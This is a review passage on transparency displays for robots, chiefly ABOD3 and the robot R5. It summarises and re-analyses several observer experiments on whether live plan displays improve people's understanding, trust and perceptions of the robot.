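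In a study with 60 participants, people using the full assistant did better than both people without it and the assistant on its own. The study varied the assistance, so it did not measure how much the coloured tree contributed. The tasks were deterministic, with good solutions of around 15 nodes, which makes them easier to debug than a robot that occasionally hits a box.

Of Ghzouli and colleagues' respondents who answered the question, 72% thought that behaviour trees made a robot's missions and decisions easier to understand, and 10% thought they made them harder to understand. Respondents differed on whether lay people benefit too. One found that less technical colleagues appreciated the picture, while another noticed an improvement only with fellow developers.

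Deciding how much detail to put in the tree was difficult for 84.4%. At the Swedish company, even a short task with a few possible branches produced an unwieldy tree. Hiding subtrees, as ABOD3 does, makes such a tree easier to look at, but someone still has to maintain all of it.

Debugging is still difficult, especially for large trees. Three respondents blamed limited library support, and another found BehaviorTree.CPP hard to debug outside its development mode. One practitioner described having to keep track of conditions in a distant part of the tree while working deep in one branch. R5's collisions were a small example of the same difficulty. They came from how two Drives interacted, so a developer could have inspected either Drive alone without finding the fault.

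## What experiments with observers found

In 2017 Wortham and colleagues published two experiments testing whether ABOD3 helped people who knew nothing about R5's plan understand the robot. Both compared people who saw only the robot with people who also saw the plan lighting up. Those who saw the plan gave clearly better explanations on average, though many still misunderstood the robot.

### A video and a science centre

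The first experiment took place online with 45 participants. The researchers divided them into two groups with similar numbers of programmers and a similar mix of men and women. One group watched a five-minute video of R5 in a pen with various objects and a researcher who interacted with it. The other group saw the same events with ABOD3's diagram alongside. The researchers had hidden the lower levels of the plan, so these viewers saw mainly the six Drives, with readable names. Nobody explained the diagram to them.

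The second experiment ran for three days at At-Bristol, a science centre. Visitors sat beside the pen and watched R5 for at least three minutes before filling in a questionnaire. A large monitor in front of the pen showed ABOD3 live during some periods but not others. Children took part too, but the results cover only the 55 adults.

Participants in both experiments explained in their own words what the robot's task was, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher compared the answers with R5's actual Drives and behaviours, without knowing which group each answer came from. An accurate answer scored 2, a partly accurate one 1, and a wrong or missing one 0. In the video experiment, the researchers dropped the question about stopping, which turned out to be ambiguous because R5 also pauses to scan. This left a maximum score of 6.

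| | Video only (22 people) | Video with ABOD3 (23) | Live robot only (28) | Live robot with ABOD3 (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Mean rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |

If ABOD3 made no difference, gaps in accuracy this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred experiments (p = 0.0065 for the video and p = 0.0013 for the live robot). The printed means and standard deviations give effect sizes of about 0.86 and 0.92 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. (Wortham and colleagues gave 0.53 in their 2016 report on the video experiment, but that does not match the means they printed.)

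Scores also varied more among viewers who saw the ABOD3 display. In both experiments, the standard deviation was about 2.1 with the display and 1.4 without it. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 6 would have a standard deviation of 2, so ABOD3 probably helped some viewers a lot and others hardly at all.

### What viewers still got wrong

Some of the strangest explanations came from people with science or engineering degrees who had seen the display. One thought R5 was making a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people who lack an accurate model build a plausible story from the surroundings and what they already know about robots.

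For the live experiment, the researchers reworded the question about stopping to mention that the robot's lights go out. Only six people answered it correctly, although the monitor showed the Sleep Drive lighting up at those moments. Highlighting a label apparently doesn't help much if viewers are looking at the robot or don't connect the label with what the robot is doing.

People at the science centre were also more confident with the display. Of the 27 who had it, 24 said they understood what the robot was trying to do, compared with 14 of the 28 who did not. These answers are not directly comparable with the accuracy scores, because someone can understand the robot's aim without being able to explain its lights. Still, 89% is a high proportion for a group that averaged well under two-thirds of the marks.

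Speech may widen the gap between how well observers think they understand a robot and how well they actually do. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot speak its choices of behaviour aloud, and observers' understanding improved about as much as with the visual display. Wortham's thesis reports that people who watched a talking robot on video were much more likely to say they understood it. He wonders whether talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones.

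### How well the two experiments hold up

The biggest uncertainty is what people learned from the display. R5's job is to look for humans, and one of the labels on the screen was "Detect Human". A viewer could identify the robot's task by reading that label, without noticing when it lit up or how one Drive replaced another. The experiments had no third group that saw a plain list of the Drives without live highlighting, so they show that ABOD3 gave people useful information, but not how much of the benefit came from showing the plan in real time.

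The labels may also have weakened the blind marking. The marker did not know which group each answer came from, but words like "roam" would hint that the writer had seen the diagram. There was no second marker to check the scores against. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* avoids this problem by using a different measure.

That 2025 study measured the percentage of correct guesses about whether the robot could see an object, so scoring the answers required no judgment. In a similar test for R5, researchers could stop the video and ask observers what the robot will do next.

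At the science centre, whether visitors saw the display depended on when they came, so the groups could have differed in other ways. Those who saw it were younger (40 on average, against 48), and nine of them had science or engineering degrees, against five of the others. Visitors who sat together might also have discussed the robot. These problems are less worrying because the video experiment did not have them and produced almost the same gain.

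The report of the live experiment contains two apparent slips. Wortham and colleagues print 55 degrees of freedom, but a comparison of 28 people with 27 should have 53 (the number of people minus the number of groups). Recalculating from their means gives the same p-value, so this does not affect the result. They also keep the 0-to-6 scale, although restoring the question about stopping should have raised the maximum to 8. Wortham's thesis puts the best accuracy in any of his experiments at 59%, which matches 3.52 out of 6. The same score out of 8 would be 44%, but the difference between the groups would remain.

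Wortham also ran experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and reports that the improvement held across a diverse international sample. The result therefore probably did not depend on who visited a science centre in Bristol. It is less clear how well it would apply to a robot with a much larger plan.

### The phone study

In 2019 Rotsidis and colleagues tested ABOD3-AR, the phone version, with 45 people over five days at an arts centre. Most used computers regularly but had no scientific or technical background. Participants watched the robot R5 in a pen for at least three minutes, with or without the app, then rated R5 on scales from 1 to 5 from Godspeed, a standard questionnaire.

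The p-values below are recalculations from the printed means and standard deviations.

| Rating (the higher end of the scale) | Without the app | With the app | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 2.39 | 3.27 | 0.01 |
| Lively | 3.30 | 4.14 | 0.002 |
| Friendly | 3.17 | 3.77 | 0.04 |
| Organic | 1.91 | 1.45 | 0.16 |
| Lifelike | 1.96 | 1.95 | Above 0.9 |
| Intelligent | 3.17 | 3.14 | Above 0.9 |

Rotsidis and colleagues report the differences in the first three rows as significant, but they tested eleven ratings without correcting for the number of tests. If the app had no effect and the ratings were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A simple correction divides that threshold by eleven, to about 0.0045. Only the difference for "lively" remains significant at that level, although the paper prints its p-value as 0.02, which understates the strength of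 the result.

The group labels are also inconsistent. In the description of the method, Group 1 has the app, but in the results and discussion, Group 2 does. The second version is probably right, because Group 2's sample answers mention roaming and detecting humans. If the first were right, the findings would be reversed.

Participants also said whether they would trust a robot like R5 in their home. Seventeen of the 20 who answered in the app group said yes, compared with 11 of 20 in the other group. Rotsidis and colleagues used a chi-square test, which gives p = 0.038, but this test uses an approximation that can overstate the evidence from small samples. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, gives p of about 0.08, so the evidence for greater trust is borderline.

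Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that the app eased some people's worries, for instance by letting them see that R5 has no equipment for recording sound or pictures. But the app shows the robot's plan, not its equipment, and one person who used it answered that the robot was "Occasionally taking pictures". The study also did not vary R5's reliability, so it could not show whether the app helped people judge when to trust the robot or only made them trust it more.

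The study's main hypothesis was that people with the app would form more accurate mental models. Rotsidis and colleagues conclude that this happened, but they print only a random selection of answers and no accuracy scores. The ratings don't show whether people's models were accurate, because people can like a display without understanding it. In *See What I Mean?* (2025), 37 people worked with robots that had different kinds of display. Animated displays led to more trust and satisfaction, but people did best at the task with static eyes. How well people thought they understood a display was only weakly related to how well they read it.

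### Whether the display makes a robot seem more human

Theodorou's thesis reports that in three studies, people with access to live plan information saw robots as less human-like. The published ratings offer little support for this. In the video experiment, more people thought the robot was "thinking" when they saw ABOD3. Wortham and colleagues report a p-value of 0.050 for this difference, but Fisher's test gives about 0.08. The live experiment showed no significant difference, and in the phone study 10 of 20 app users and 11 of 21 others thought the robot was thinking. The display did not change ratings of intelligence in any of the three studies.

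Wortham and colleagues had expected people who saw the plan to use fewer human terms for the robot. They suggest that most people think moving around a room is easy, and so are surprised by how many steps R5 goes through. Rotsidis and colleagues similarly attribute "lively" to the app, which shows the planner working even while the robot is still. On that account, "lively" reasonably describes the planner and need not mean that anyone mistook R5 for a living thing.

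Some evidence supports Theodorou's view. Several people without the app called R5 "he" and no app users did, though Rotsidis and colleagues do not say how many people used the pronoun. App users also rated the robot as less organic, but that difference could easily be chance.

Results with other robots are also mixed. *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study in which showing people the goals of the robot Pepper may have led them to attribute more agency to it. In *Here's Looking at You, Robot*, people debated a moral dilemma with a robot. Extra information on a screen made the robot seem more competent but did not affect how warm it seemed or how much of a mind it seemed to have.

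The robot's body had a clearer effect. When Wortham put a simple bee-like cover on his robot, people rated it as more intelligent and likeable than the bare machine, even though the two behaved almost identically. They also understood the covered robot better, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the cover drew attention away from the transparency display, so the display added less to their understanding. A separate screen may therefore not fully make up for a misleading body, since it only helps people who look at it.

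The display did not seem to make R5 less appealing, which had been a concern for companion robots. At the science centre, 12 people who saw ABOD3 said they felt happy and 10 said they felt excited, compared with 5 for each feeling among those who did not see it. The overall difference in reported emotion was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and a few minutes with a tracked robot is weak evidence of how people would respond to a companion robot.

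### Results from other research groups

Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues ran an online experiment that comes close to the comparison missing from the work on R5 (*Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency*, 2021). Participants had to teach a simulated robot three regions of an apartment by leading it around and typing commands. They all watched a video about how the robot chose its behaviours and had a diagram of those behaviours on the screen. For some, the diagram also changed live, with conditions turning green or red and the current behaviour growing larger.

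The analysis covered 81 people. The live diagram did not significantly improve their answers to multiple-choice questions about the robot's decision process. Of those who had only the live diagram, 81% taught the robot all three regions, compared with 65% of those with the static one. Hindemith and colleagues take this as a sign that the live diagram helped in ways their questions did not measure. They did not test the difference, though, and with about 20 people in each group, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.3.

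Some participants also programmed the robot's behaviours by following a tutorial. They learned significantly more about how the robot worked, but only 60% completed the task, partly because some ran out of time on the programming. People who completed the task knew more about the robot on average. They also tended to see it as less human-like, although the paper gives two different p-values for this, 0.0158 and 0.0518. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so failure might have changed how they saw the robot.

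The result is compatible with the Bath experiments, because Hindemith and colleagues' comparison group already had a diagram and an explanation, while the Bath comparison group had neither. Together, the studies suggest that much of ABOD3's benefit to newcomers could come from naming the robot's goals, and less from the live highlighting.

In *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the plan. Thirty-five people typed instructions for two robot arms to do kitchen tasks such as setting a table, and each tried three versions of the interface. One hid the plan, another showed its main steps, and the full version let people open those steps, run them one at a time in a simulation and edit them.

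Showing only the main steps did not significantly change how transparent people found the robot. They rated its transparency 4.77 out of 7 with the full version and 4.34 with the plan hidden (p = 0.026). The ratings used statements such as "It is clear to me what the robot does", so they measure how well people felt they understood the robot, not whether they were right. The full version also felt like more work than showing only the main steps, especially on the easiest task, and people completed no more of their tasks with it.
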